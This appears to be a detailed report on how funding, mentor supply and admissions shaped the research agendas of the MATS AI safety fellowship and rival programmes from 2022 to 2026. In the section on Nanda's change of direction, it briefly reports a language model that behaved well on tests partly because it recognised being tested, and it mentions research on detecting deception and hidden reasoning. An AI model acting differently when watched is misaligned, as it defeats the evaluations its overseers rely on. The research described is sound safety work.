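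Smaller donors made a noticeable difference to these cohorts. Rocket and colleagues thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "Speculation Grantors", as well as Open Philanthropy, for making the summer 2023 cohort possible. For winter 2023-24, Manifund donors paid for 8.5 extra fellows at $22,400 each, or about $190,000.

By 2025 MATS depended almost entirely on one source. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20.0 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures that year, about 96% of its cash donations and more than the table's $15.4 million total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000 and Manifund about $10,000. For 2026, MATS lists no cash donations, only ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI worth an estimated $120,000. The 2025 grants may still be paying for the 2026 cohorts, or the list may be out of date.

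### What Kidd said about funders' preferences

In a 2023 comment on the summer retrospective, Kidd described MATS's mentor portfolio as "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He largely agreed with those preferences but wanted a wider range of funders so that MATS could support more speculative research. He asked readers to tell him about any large funders they knew of.

This is the clearest public evidence that funders influenced the mix. It suggests that funders made speculative agendas harder to support, which would have helped established experimental work, including interpretability. Kidd did not name a funder or give an example of a mentor MATS had turned down for this reason. Since MATS rejected only about two prospective mentors that summer, funders' preferences can't have excluded many applicants. They may have had more effect on whom MATS approached.

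Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that funders' enthusiasm for particular mentors influenced MATS's budget. That enthusiasm could also change the mix of research areas. Suppose a funder will pay for 60 fellows, or for 64 if MATS adds a particular interpretability researcher who takes four. Interpretability gains four fellows and no other stream loses any. If the funder is equally enthusiastic about a governance researcher instead, governance gains the four fellows.

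MATS used its mentors to attract donations. While raising money for summer 2024, Kidd gave donors a link to the mentors announced so far and hoped to announce more once MATS had confirmed further funding. No public example exists of a funder giving more because of a named mentor, so it is impossible to say which agendas gained from this.

### More money can make the mix more supply-driven

A funder that increases MATS's budget also affects the mix of research, even if it has no view on agendas. With enough money, MATS can give every mentor the places they ask for, so the mix depends more on the supply of mentors.

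In winter 2024-25, mentor applicants wanted 143 more fellows than MATS planned for. Kidd put the cost of an additional fellow at $35,000 in late 2024, so funding all 143 would have cost about $5 million. Interpretability would then have had 28% of the cohort, its share of mentor applicants, if enough suitable people had applied and every mentor applicant had wanted the same number of fellows. It actually had 23%, so the extra money would have partly undone MATS's rebalancing.

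A funder that wants a different mix therefore has to do more than give money. It could attach a condition to its grant, or trust organisers who already have a view about the balance. Open Philanthropy appears to have relied on the organisers.

### Conditions and earmarked gifts

On its earlier pages about MATS, Open Philanthropy described the program as offering mentorship in AI alignment, but from November 2023 onwards it wrote "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". Kidd used the same phrase in his own appeal for donations, so Open Philanthropy may have copied it from MATS rather than meaning to request more interpretability. It set no minimum or maximum for any of the three fields on these pages.

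The 2024 grants came from Open Philanthropy's team for "capacity building", which aims to increase the number of people and organisations working on global catastrophic risks. Such a team might judge a fellowship mainly by how many good researchers it produces, and leave the choice of research topics to the organisers.

Some grants were only for research expenses. In December 2024, MATS received $660,000 for its winter cohort, according to Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*. Another $2,321,550 for the same cohort followed in March 2025, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*. Together the grants come to about $39,000 for each of the 77 fellows. The money was open to every agenda, but it probably helped some more than others, since a fellow training language models can spend far more on computing than one writing about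 policy.

The Manifund donations for winter 2023-24 went towards general support, and the appeal did not offer donors a choice of mentor. Rocket and colleagues singled out one donor, Tristan Hume, who had a budget to give away on Manifund and, according to the site, worked on interpretability at Anthropic. In his comment on Manifund, Hume praised the calibre of the people he had met through MATS, giving the example of Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research as a fellow had helped to inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Hume may have valued MATS partly because it trained people in his own field, but he named no mentor and set no condition in that comment.

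Donors could not have made interpretability the largest agenda, even if they had privately asked for all 8.5 extra places to go to it. Without those places, it would still have had about 19.5 of 54.5 fellows (36%), more than any other agenda.

The $68,294 that the Cooperative AI Foundation gave MATS in January 2025 is more likely to have been earmarked. The foundation is named after a single research subject, and the sum would have paid for about two fellows at the price Kidd was quoting. This is a guess, because MATS's list of donations does not give the gift's purpose.

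### People who both mentored and gave money

Manifund gives some AI safety experts, whom it calls regrantors, budgets to spend on projects they choose. Several have also mentored at MATS or advised it on mentors.

Neel Nanda has been able to take on fellows, pay some of their projects' costs and fund similar work by other people. Manifund has put more than $600,000 into his grant budget since 2024. From it he has given $16,047 for computing to four MATS fellows, $19,200 to a project that appears to come from his own stream, and $55,000 for independent research on sparse autoencoders. But his largest grant, $200,000, went to Forethought, a research group outside his own field of interpretability.

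Manifund encouraged mentors to fund people they had taught. When it announced the scheme, Manifund (2025) said it was less excited by Evan Hubinger's grant to MATS than by his grants to his own MATS mentees, who were less visible and had less money. Funding former mentees makes sense for a small donor, because a mentor knows things about them that other grantmakers don't. It also favours agendas with large streams, because a mentor who has supervised 50 people knows many more candidates for a grant than one who has supervised five.

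Funders had more direct influence through the advisers who rated prospective mentors for winter 2024-25. Adam Gleave, one of the ten named advisers, had managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund from 2020 to 2022. Nanda and Hobbhahn were also among the ten, and both were regrantors in 2025. Their ratings did not commit anyone's money. Any influence these three had did not protect interpretability, which had the lowest acceptance rate that winter.

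Outside the panel, MATS also interviewed funders, among others, about the skills AI safety organisations needed. It held 31 of these interviews in early 2024 and another 23 in late 2025. Such interviews help fellows find jobs, but they can also reinforce the existing mix of agendas, because an agenda that already has many organisations and grants will have more people asking for new staff.

### Grants after the fellowship

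Funders had more control over which fellows continued their research. After winter 2023-24, 42 fellows asked the Long-Term Future Fund to support them during the four-month extension. The fund accepted 30 (71%). Another five already had grants they could use.

Funders' decisions also affected whom MATS admitted to its extension. MATS considered the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan, and whether the fellow had secured outside money. It treated a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy as an independent judgement of the fellow's work.

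The fund could have greatly changed the mix of agendas at this stage. Suppose 18 of the 42 applicants worked on interpretability, in line with its 44% share of the cohort. Interpretability fellows would then have made up 6 of the 30 people funded (20%) if they received all 12 rejections, and 18 (60%) if they received none. The success rates for each agenda are not public, so the real figure could be anywhere in that range.

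The fund's application form influenced even fellows who never applied, because MATS redesigned its compulsory research plan around it. Thomas Larsen, a grantmaker from the fund, also ran a workshop on how the fund made decisions. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows felt unconfident about writing a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. The research plan may have favoured projects with an obvious practical use, but it did not name a preferred agenda.

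Open Philanthropy, MATS's main funder, had also supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so the fund was not fully independent of it. In mid-2023, the fund was trying to become more independent, and Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund was also short of money and had become stricter about grants. It estimated that its new standard would have ruled out 28% of its earlier 2022 grants.

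Open Philanthropy also funded extensions directly. It gave the company Conjecture $457,380 for offices and operations in London, and its *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* lists a second grant of $245,000. Another $709,567 went to AI Safety Support in October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026). Grants like these let more fellows continue, whatever they were studying.

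### Grants that produced new mentors

A funder can also change a later cohort by helping a promising researcher start an organisation. The best example is Timaeus, Jesse Hoogland's developmental interpretability group. In 2023, four regrantors gave the project $143,200, according to Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. They included Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and Kidd. Hoogland returned to MATS as a mentor that winter.

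Each of these decisions was reasonable on its own, and none required a view about how many interpretability fellows MATS should have. Hoogland might still have become a mentor without the grant, but he would have had less support for the research he offered fellows.

According to Manifund (2026), Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million in Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. Manifund estimates that the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million if it had been an investment. Manifund is a fundraiser describing its biggest success, and most small grants have no comparable result.

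Such grants also helped produce mentors in other agendas. In 2023, Hume, Hubinger and a third regrantor gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded. Apollo became known for evaluating whether AI systems scheme against their developers, and by summer 2024 Hobbhahn was an evaluations mentor. So money from an interpretability researcher helped establish a mentor in another subject. But Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so Hobbhahn might well have mentored anyway.

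### Rebalancing research without rebalancing fellowships

Funders seem to have moved away from interpretability in their research grants. *Why I funded PIBBSS* (Kidd, September 2024) described a trend among large AI safety funders away from interpretability and agent foundations. Kidd thought they had turned towards applied research and towards basic research useful for governance, such as evaluations. He was explaining his personal grant of $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that supports more exploratory work, and he worried that the programme might be moving towards mainstream interpretability.

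The timing fits the fall in interpretability's share of MATS fellows. Funders may have encouraged the fall, or they and MATS may have reached the same conclusion separately. MATS had announced its plan by May 2024, before Kidd described the trend.

A change in research grants does not automatically change a fellowship. If a funder stops supporting interpretability projects, established researchers may switch subjects or look for other money. But an interpretability researcher on salary at Google DeepMind can still mentor ten fellows, and MATS can still pay the fellows' costs from a general grant. The fellows may not notice the change until they apply for their own grants. Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for technical safety proposals could likewise change which projects it funded without changing how MATS divided its places.

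Manifund came closest to an explicit policy of balancing research subjects. When it chose regrantors for 2025, it wanted them to cover a range of fields, including evaluations, mechanistic interpretability and AI policy. This rule applied to who would give out research money and had no direct effect on fellowship places.

These grant descriptions and announcements record no attempt by a funder to correct the mix of MATS fellows. The only stated attempt came from MATS itself. Funders may still have been unhappy with the mix or helped to change it. Grant descriptions are usually only a paragraph or two long, and a programme officer could have raised the subject in a private conversation, in a grant agreement or on the advisory panel.

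A funder that wanted more governance fellows could also have paid for them elsewhere. In 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $2,344,072 to the AI fellowships run by ERA, which Akash had cited as an example of how to recruit more people into governance.

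## Other fellowships, 2022 to 2026

MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets them choose fellows. Other AI safety fellowships have set their mix of research agendas differently. Redwood Research picked one agenda for all its fellows, ERA admits fellows to separate tracks and then matches them with mentors, and SPAR lets qualified researchers post their own projects within broad limits.

### Redwood's interpretability programme, winter 2022-23

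The non-profit Redwood Research first ran REMIX, a programme in Berkeley, in the winter when MATS was running its second full cohort. REMIX was designed as a month-long group effort, and everyone in it worked on mechanistic interpretability. Redwood expected 30 to 50 participants and did not ask for experience in the subject. Participants didn't need research plans either, because Redwood's staff directed the work by default, as it told a prospective applicant.

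Participants tried to explain how a small language model, usually GPT-2-small, does a particular task. Redwood's own researchers had already studied one such task, in which the model reads a sentence about Bob and Alice and predicts that Alice gives an apple to Bob. The researchers found the parts of the model that seemed responsible, but disabling them made surprisingly little difference because other parts changed their behaviour to compensate.

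A standard method made it easier for Redwood to supervise so many newcomers. It had developed "causal scrubbing", an algorithm that turns a proposed explanation into a large set of tests, which can disprove the explanation but not prove it. Redwood planned to require these tests for every serious result participants submitted for internal review, which would make the work much faster to check. It also wanted some participants to arrive early, learn the tools and lead teams, so they would do part of the supervision.

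At this scale, one organisation's choice of agenda could noticeably affect the field. MATS had 58 fellows that winter. If REMIX had 30 participants, at least 34% of the people in the two programmes worked on interpretability, and if it had 50, at least 46% did. These minimums exclude any MATS fellows who worked on interpretability. Interpretability's share of the research time was probably lower, because many REMIX participants stayed for only a month.

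Redwood chose the subject partly to train people and to practise running large projects, according to Buck Shlegeris, who also guessed that the research would justify its cost. He worried that the team was studying behaviours because they were easy to explain, which he called "streetlight interpretability". A subject that newcomers can start on after a week's training appeals to anyone who wants to train dozens of them, whether or not it is the most important one.

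Such a programme's agenda also depends on one employer's plans, which can change quickly. Shlegeris, for example, was working on control by the next winter.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also supplies its fellows' main mentors from its own team, but gives fellows more choice. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024*, fellows spend the first week or two exploring topics, then settle on a proposal with advice from their mentors and the director. They choose their own question within the field GovAI determines.

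### Astra and the mentors missing from MATS, winter 2023-24

The Astra Fellowship began in January 2024, in the same month and city as MATS's winter cohort. Its organiser, Constellation, planned for about 20 fellows. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 13 advisers (the programme's term for mentors), so each would have about 1.5 fellows on average. Three advisers worked at Open Philanthropy, two each at Anthropic, Redwood, METR and OpenAI's governance team, and one each at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

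Five of the 13 worked mainly on governance or broad strategic questions: Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden from Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo from OpenAI. A commenter on Constellation's announcement, apparently writing for MATS, told applicants that MATS had no governance mentors that winter and that Astra was "an obviously better choice" for people mainly interested in governance. The two programmes were therefore specialising as well as competing.

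The same commenter said that Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans were mentoring in both programs, but only Hubinger ended up among MATS's 23 mentors. The other three were still on Astra's list after its applications had closed, so competition is a likely reason they were absent from MATS, though the list may have been out of date and any of the three could have had other reasons. If Astra did draw them away, it raised interpretability's share at MATS by about five percentage points.

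Kokotajlo and Ngo had both declined to take MATS fellows beyond the training phase the previous winter, but a year later both were advising at Astra. They were willing to mentor in some circumstances, so the shortage of governance mentors was at least partly specific to MATS. Convenience may have been one reason they advised at Astra, because Constellation expected most advisers to work frequently from the same office as the fellows.

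Constellation has not published the subjects of that cohort's projects, so any combined figure for the two programmes is a rough estimate. If none of Astra's 20 fellows worked on interpretability, 28 of the 83 fellows across both programmes did, or 34%. If three of Astra's fellows did, the share was 37%. In either case, the newcomers doing mentored research in Berkeley that winter had a more balanced mix of agendas than MATS's fellows alone.

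Astra's list of advisers also had gaps. One commenter thought most of them worked on interpretability or on evaluations and demonstrations, or broadly shared Paul Christiano's view of the alignment problem. Christiano is an influential alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. Other commenters wanted more agent foundations research and mentioned David Dalrymple's formal models of the world. Dalrymple was mentoring at MATS that winter, so the two programs' mentors partly filled each other's gaps.

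Astra now lasts five months. Its 2026 call for applicants, *Astra Fellowship*, divides the programme into an empirical stream and a strategy and governance stream, so part of the programme is reserved for governance.

### PIBBSS, summer 2024

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers from other fields that study complex or intelligent behaviour and pairs them with alignment mentors. The researchers typically have a doctorate or are close to one. In summer 2024, the programme had 12 fellows in London and at least nine mentors, an average of at most about 1.3 fellows per mentor.

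When PIBBSS invited expressions of interest for 2025, it asked people which research areas interested them and said the answers would help it approach suitable mentors and funders. Prospective fellows could therefore influence who was asked to mentor, which brings PIBBSS closer than MATS to applicant-driven allocation.

The 2024 projects were varied. Aron Vallinder studied how cooperation develops over generations of language models. Euan McLean designed experiments to look for consciousness in these models, and Magdalena Wache worked on the mathematics of cause and effect at different levels of abstraction. Shaun Raviv was preparing to write about AI safety as a journalist.

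Interpretability was still a substantial part of the cohort. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders and found that the features they identify tend to occur together. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the theory behind developmental interpretability. Two more projects, on measuring a model's beliefs as it reasons and on the geometry of how models learn from their prompts, could also count as interpretability. Two to four of the 12 fellows, or 17% to 33%, therefore worked on it.

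Fellows recruited from other disciplines therefore still took up interpretability, a popular agenda. A biologist who moves into AI safety needs a mentor and a problem, and interpretability had plenty of both. The organisers noticed that projects dealt more with present-day AI systems than in 2023. For 2025 they planned to restore some balance between technical and theoretical work, and to explore having funders support particular research directions. Such funding would give priorities more influence over the mix of projects, although in a cohort of 12 a single project changes an agenda's share by about eight percentage points.

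### ERA, 2024 to 2026

ERA, based in Cambridge, England, comes closest to setting the mix by track, with separate tracks for technical safety, governance and technical governance. ERA's *About the Fellowship* calls it "a talent-first programme". It accepts people on their individual merits and then tries to match them with mentors. Fellows can work on questions they consider important, with a mentor from their field. The mentors come from universities, AI companies, government and think-tanks.

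Two examples suggest how much fellows' earlier research and interests shape their projects. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists Einar Urdshals, a physicist whose earlier AI safety research was on interpretability and agent foundations. As a fellow, Urdshals applied the theory behind developmental interpretability to small models. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Cath Ge-Wang, an Oxford undergraduate interested in control, who worked with two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute on testing for misaligned behaviour.

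Akash, who presented ERA as a model for MATS, said that two-thirds of ERA's 2024 fellows would work on governance or technical governance. The share is almost the same in ERA's lists *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* and *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*.

| ERA cohort | Technical safety | Technical governance | Governance | Total | Share in the two governance tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 30 | 70% |
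| Winter 2026 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 26 | 65% |

Comparing fellows by track slightly overstates ERA's difference from MATS. In summer 2025, ERA's technical governance track included a benchmark for breaches of American housing law, a test of how well AI models could run influence operations, a forecast of when AI agents would gain important abilities, and a model trained to show self-preservation. MATS might well have classed all four as evaluations. A fellow in ERA's technical safety track was studying safety frameworks for AI companies, which MATS might have classed as governance. Reclassifying those five fellows would leave governance with 18 of the 30, or 60%, still several times its share in any MATS cohort with published figures. Only three of the 30 had project titles that suggest interpretability.

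Mentor supply also influenced ERA's decision to focus on AI. The fellowship once covered other risks too. In explaining the change, ERA described Cambridge as an ideal place to find mentors with AI expertise, but it gave more weight to the success of its AI alumni. Its organisers still consider mentors scarce, and ERA said in its call for the January 2027 cohort that only "a handful of mentors and organisations" were working on its mission.

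A governance fellow at ERA seems to cost about as much as an extra fellow at MATS. The 2025 grant of about $2.3 million covered two fellowships and a conference, according to Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*. If the fellowships were the two cohorts in the table, the grant comes to about $42,000 per fellow. Kidd's figure for each additional MATS fellow is $40,800.

### SPAR, 2025 and 2026

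SPAR comes closest to letting the supply of mentors decide what fellows work on. Mentors propose projects, write the application questions and choose their fellows. They can take as many fellows as they like, or none, and SPAR asks them to spend two to ten hours a week on supervision. Mentors need roughly the experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow.

This made it easy for SPAR to grow. It offered 46 projects in spring 2025 and about 80 that autumn, and listed 137 for spring 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. Kairos, the charity that runs SPAR, reports 309 fellows for autumn 2025 on its page *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale*, or nearly four per project. SPAR's fellows work only 5 to 20 hours a week, so each does much less research than a MATS fellow.

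SPAR counted its spring 2026 projects by subject:

| Subject | Projects | Share of 137 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | about 58 | 42% |
| Policy and governance | about 45 | 33% |
| Security | about 21 | 15% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 11 | 8% |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 | 5% |
| AI welfare | 6 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many projects have several labels. One project by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun, on detecting harmful intent from a model's internal signals, is labeled as alignment, control and mechanistic interpretability.

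Mechanistic interpretability's share of fellows may also have been higher than 13%. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications and the least popular received five, so some mentors could choose from far more people than others. If each mechanistic interpretability project had taken twice as many fellows as the average other project, the field's share of fellows would have been about 23%, the same as interpretability's share at MATS in winter 2024-25.

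A single mentor can still add several projects on one subject at SPAR. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think-tank in Washington, posted at least three of the 11 biosecurity projects. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted at least three projects on how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI development.

The organisers have some influence as well. SPAR reported a substantial increase in the share of policy projects for autumn 2025, to more than 30 of about 80. Its organisers also decide which subjects are eligible, and they added biosecurity in spring 2026.

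One of SPAR's rules may cause its mix of research subjects to reflect the mix at MATS. Senior researchers can propose a project on anything within SPAR's scope, but junior doctoral students and MATS fellows must stay close to the subject they already work on. A MATS cohort with many interpretability fellows will therefore produce more people who can offer interpretability projects at SPAR. Robert Krzyzanowski, who worked with Nanda and Conmy as a MATS fellow in winter 2023-24, mentored a spring 2026 project that uses interpretability to study why models hide their reasoning.

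### When mentors move between programmes

Kidd blamed MATS's shortage of governance mentors partly on rival fellowships. In 2024 he said that MATS would try to support many of ERA's governance mentors if ERA disappeared. Recruiting mentors from a rival that is still running can change MATS's mix of mentors without changing the field's.

Suppose MATS had persuaded Kokotajlo and Ngo to leave Astra in winter 2023-24, and each had taken two fellows. Governance would have gained four places at MATS and lost four at Astra, so the total would have risen only if Astra had replaced the two with other governance mentors. Because MATS was short of money, it would have had to take the four places from other agendas, while Astra would have had four to reassign. If MATS had taken its four from interpretability and Astra had given its four to interpretability, the combined mix of agendas would not have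 changed.

Turning mentors away can have a similar result. MATS rejected 17 people who applied to mentor interpretability research in winter 2024-25, when it had ten fewer interpretability fellows than the previous winter. Most of the 17 were probably experienced enough to mentor at SPAR. SPAR projects average nearly four fellows, so three of these applicants running one project each could have supervised more than ten fellows. Replacing the lost research hours would have taken about three times as many projects, because SPAR is part-time. There is no public record of how many of the 17 mentored elsewhere.

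However, the total time that mentors give to programmes can grow. SPAR grew by about half between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 without lowering its bar for mentors, which means many capable people had not been mentoring there before. Some may have come from other programmes, but it is unlikely that all did. A remote project that takes two hours a week suits people who would not commit to a full-time stream in Berkeley.

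A programme changes the field's mix of research most when it recruits people who would not otherwise have mentored. Senior governance researchers were a poor target in 2023 because several fellowships already wanted them. There was more room to add mentors among junior researchers and specialists in subjects such as biosecurity.

### Comparing the programmes

The table compares these programmes with two MATS cohorts. The figures for Astra and SPAR are shares of advisers and projects, because neither has published a breakdown of fellows by subject.

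| Programme and cohort | Who mainly sets the agenda | Fellows per mentor | Interpretability | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMIX, winter 2022-23 | The employer | Not published | 100% | None |
| MATS, winter 2023-24 | Mentors the organisers accept | About 3 | 44% | None or almost none |
| Astra, winter 2023-24 | Advisers the organisers choose | About 1.5 | Not published | 38% of advisers |
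| PIBBSS, summer 2024 | Fellows with their mentors | At most 1.3 | 17-33% | None |
| MATS, summer 2025 | Mentors whom advisers have rated | 1.7 | 18% | 9% |
| ERA, summer 2025 | Fellows, within tracks | Not published | About 10% | 70% |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | Mentors who post projects | About 4 per project the previous autumn | 13% of projects | 33% of projects |

Tracks do seem to keep a fellowship's mix of research areas stable. ERA's governance share stayed between 65% and 70% from 2024 to early 2026, while interpretability's share at MATS almost halved in a single year. But ERA also attracts different people from MATS. Its summer 2025 cohort included a former American diplomat, a political scientist who studies armed groups and a specialist in nuclear safeguards, who would probably not have applied to a mechanistic interpretability stream. If ERA had adopted MATS's rules, it would probably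 still have had far more governance fellows than MATS.

SPAR's mentors have more freedom than MATS's, yet its share of mechanistic interpretability work is low. This is evidence against the idea that letting mentors determine the mix of topics produces a lot of interpretability work. But governance had many more potential mentors by 2026 than in 2023, so a SPAR round as large as this one might have looked quite different three years earlier.

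The programmes also have different purposes, which influence their choice of mentors whatever the formal rule. Redwood hoped to hire some of REMIX's participants, so it trained them in its own methods. PIBBSS wants to bring academics into the field. Constellation promotes Astra as a route to a job and reports in *Astra Fellowship* that more than 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

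The winter 2023-24 rounds of MATS and Astra are the fairest to compare, because they shared a city, a season and some of the same prospective mentors. Both also started with a list of mentors the organisers had chosen. Yet more than a third of Astra's named advisers worked on governance or strategy, while MATS had no governance mentors. Because the rules were so similar, the difference most likely came from which researchers each programme could persuade to take part.

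## 2025 and 2026: mentors change direction and admissions are centralised

A mentor can change what fellows work on without leaving the programme or changing how many people they take. The research Nanda offered for summer 2026 was very different from what he had offered in 2023, although he planned to take about eight fellows, as many as the previous summer, and MATS still listed his stream under interpretability.

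### From open problems to practical uses

When Nanda began mentoring, he wanted newcomers to help explain how neural networks work, one mechanism at a time. At the end of 2022 he compiled a list of 200 open problems. MATS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Hub* links to that list, his training course outline and TransformerLens, software for recording and altering a model's internal activity as it runs.

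His early fellows' papers fit this programme. In winter 2022-23 Wes Gurnee worked on extracting concepts from "superposition", in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, so each unit plays a part in several, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. Another early project was about universality, or whether different networks learn the same mechanism for the same task. Nanda discussed it in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, where he also explained how mentoring nine people at once had helped his own research. The winter 2023-24 papers on GPT-2's attention heads and on transcoders also fit the programme.

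By February 2025, when Nanda invited applications for that summer, his list of interests looked quite different:

- models that reason at length before answering, including studies that never look inside the model
- what changes in a model during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts it to a particular use
- worrying behaviour in large models, such as pretending to be aligned
- practical tasks on which interpretability has to beat simpler methods
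- the field's own assumptions
- sparse autoencoders, his main interest in previous rounds, which he now thought unlikely to be a "silver bullet"

He wanted people to check assumptions such as that superposition is real. Gurnee had started looking for ways to extract concepts from superposition two years earlier.

The projects changed too. While on Nanda's team, Conmy led two projects through MATS, one on reasoning models and one on hidden knowledge, and both would have suited the 2025 list. They are weaker evidence than the earlier papers because MATS's account of them does not identify the fellows or their mentors.

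That August, Nanda told applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that he was "fairly pessimistic about ambitious interpretability", by which he meant completely reverse-engineering a model. He preferred "model biology", the study of a model's high-level properties, and applied interpretability, which means trying to do something useful and checking that it worked. He would still consider basic science but had a higher bar for it. Wiblin described the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead" when introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours.

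For 2026, Nanda offered projects on detecting deception, explaining why a model did something that looked concerning, and stopping models from recognising tests. A fellow might study a model's internals, or simply read its written reasoning, edit it and see what happens.

### Why Nanda changed direction

MATS dates Nanda's pessimism to mid-2024. His team explained its reasons in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately with fewer active parts, but later found improvements on that measure hard to interpret. It learned more from practical tasks, but much of what it learned was discouraging. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be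 mostly false.

The team's main example of success came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. A group led by Jack Lindsey weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, without needing a complete account of the model, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

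In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team also considered whether such work still counted as mechanistic interpretability and answered "no, it is not", though it thought the label unimportant. The team kept a set of skills and tools from 2023, such as steering a model through its internal activity, and an interest in why models behave as they do. It no longer aimed to explain a whole network mechanism by mechanism.

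The label does matter for tracking the agenda mix. MATS tagged Nanda's stream for summer 2026 with interpretability alone, and has since added "AI Control and Monitoring". In a cohort of 120, moving eight fellows from one category to the other would lower interpretability's share by about seven percentage points without changing anyone's project.

Nothing in the team's explanation suggests that MATS or a funder asked for the change. MATS had deliberately reduced interpretability's share of the winter 2024-25 cohort, when its advisers helped choose the mentors. Nanda's new direction changed what interpretability fellows worked on, so comparing the number of such fellows with a target would not have revealed it.

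Some readers thought the change was a mistake. One commenter argued that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries, which tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted the uses of a theory of mechanics. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. A third, who had criticised mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's long dominance. That complaint resembles the worry about deference in the 2023 open letter to MATS. If the field had followed a few admired researchers into a weak approach, fellows in a programme that lets mentors set the agenda would have ended up working on it too.

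More ambitious interpretability work continued elsewhere in the programme, so the same agenda label covered quite different views about what would work. According to MATS, the Alignment Research Center offered fellows with a strong mathematical background a chance in summer 2026 to work on a systematic, theoretical way of explaining what neural networks do. Conmy's stream was closer to Nanda's new approach because it measured interpretability techniques against simpler alternatives.

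### Where the admissions figures come from

Summer 2026 was also the first cohort for which MATS reviewed most applications centrally. The detailed figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 and meant to help plan the autumn cohort. It has no named author and is on a separate website, and MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly. It almost certainly uses MATS's internal data, since it draws on application scores, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey. Remarks such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI assistant did some of the work.

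MATS's website confirms that the cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, along with the general outline of the process. It does not confirm the more detailed counts, some of which conflict. For the number of people who reached the stage at which applicants chose streams, one analysis gives a figure of 804 and another gives 1,059.

### Admissions for summer 2026

Until then, streams had mostly reviewed their own applicants. Winter 2026 already had some central review, but after applicants completed a general form, MATS told them to apply directly to every stream that interested them, according to its *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*. Completed applications rose from 1,296 that winter to 2,210 in the summer, or 2,203 without duplicates, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*.

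The new process had four steps:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and 1,991 people passed.
2. Language models scored the remaining applications against written criteria. In the empirical track, for people who run machine learning experiments, roughly the top 600 went on. The total across all tracks was 804 by the lower of the two counts.
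3. Those people applied to particular streams. After interviews and tests, the streams ranked 189 people they might take.
4. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 people on a waiting list. In the end, 108 people accepted.

The score for the empirical track was a weighted average:

*score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

The technical execution score was weighted 50% on machine learning engineering, 30% on software engineering and 20% on mathematics. MATS also multiplied applicants' research scores by 0.85 if their background was adjacent to the streams they wanted, and by 0.60 if it was distant.

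An applicant who scored 4 for research skills and 3 for everything else would total 3.5 with directly relevant experience. If their background were distant, their research score would fall to 2.4 and their total to 2.7. The adjustment therefore made it harder to move into an agenda from another field.

### What moved to the centre

| Decision | Who made it in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who could mentor | MATS, with outside advisers |
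| Which applicants the streams could consider | MATS's central screen, with some exceptions |
| Which of those applicants a stream wanted | The stream's mentors |
| Which offer each applicant received | A matching process using both sides' preferences |
| What the fellow worked on | Mentors, often together with the fellow |

Only the second of these decisions clearly moved from the streams to the organisers. The screen saved mentors a great deal of reading, but it did not determine what they researched or whom they preferred among the people who passed. MATS has kept this division. For winter 2027, applicants first take a reasoning test. Those who pass in the empirical track then take tests of research taste and programming, while those in the other tracks go straight to applying to streams. Mentors rank the people who apply to their streams.

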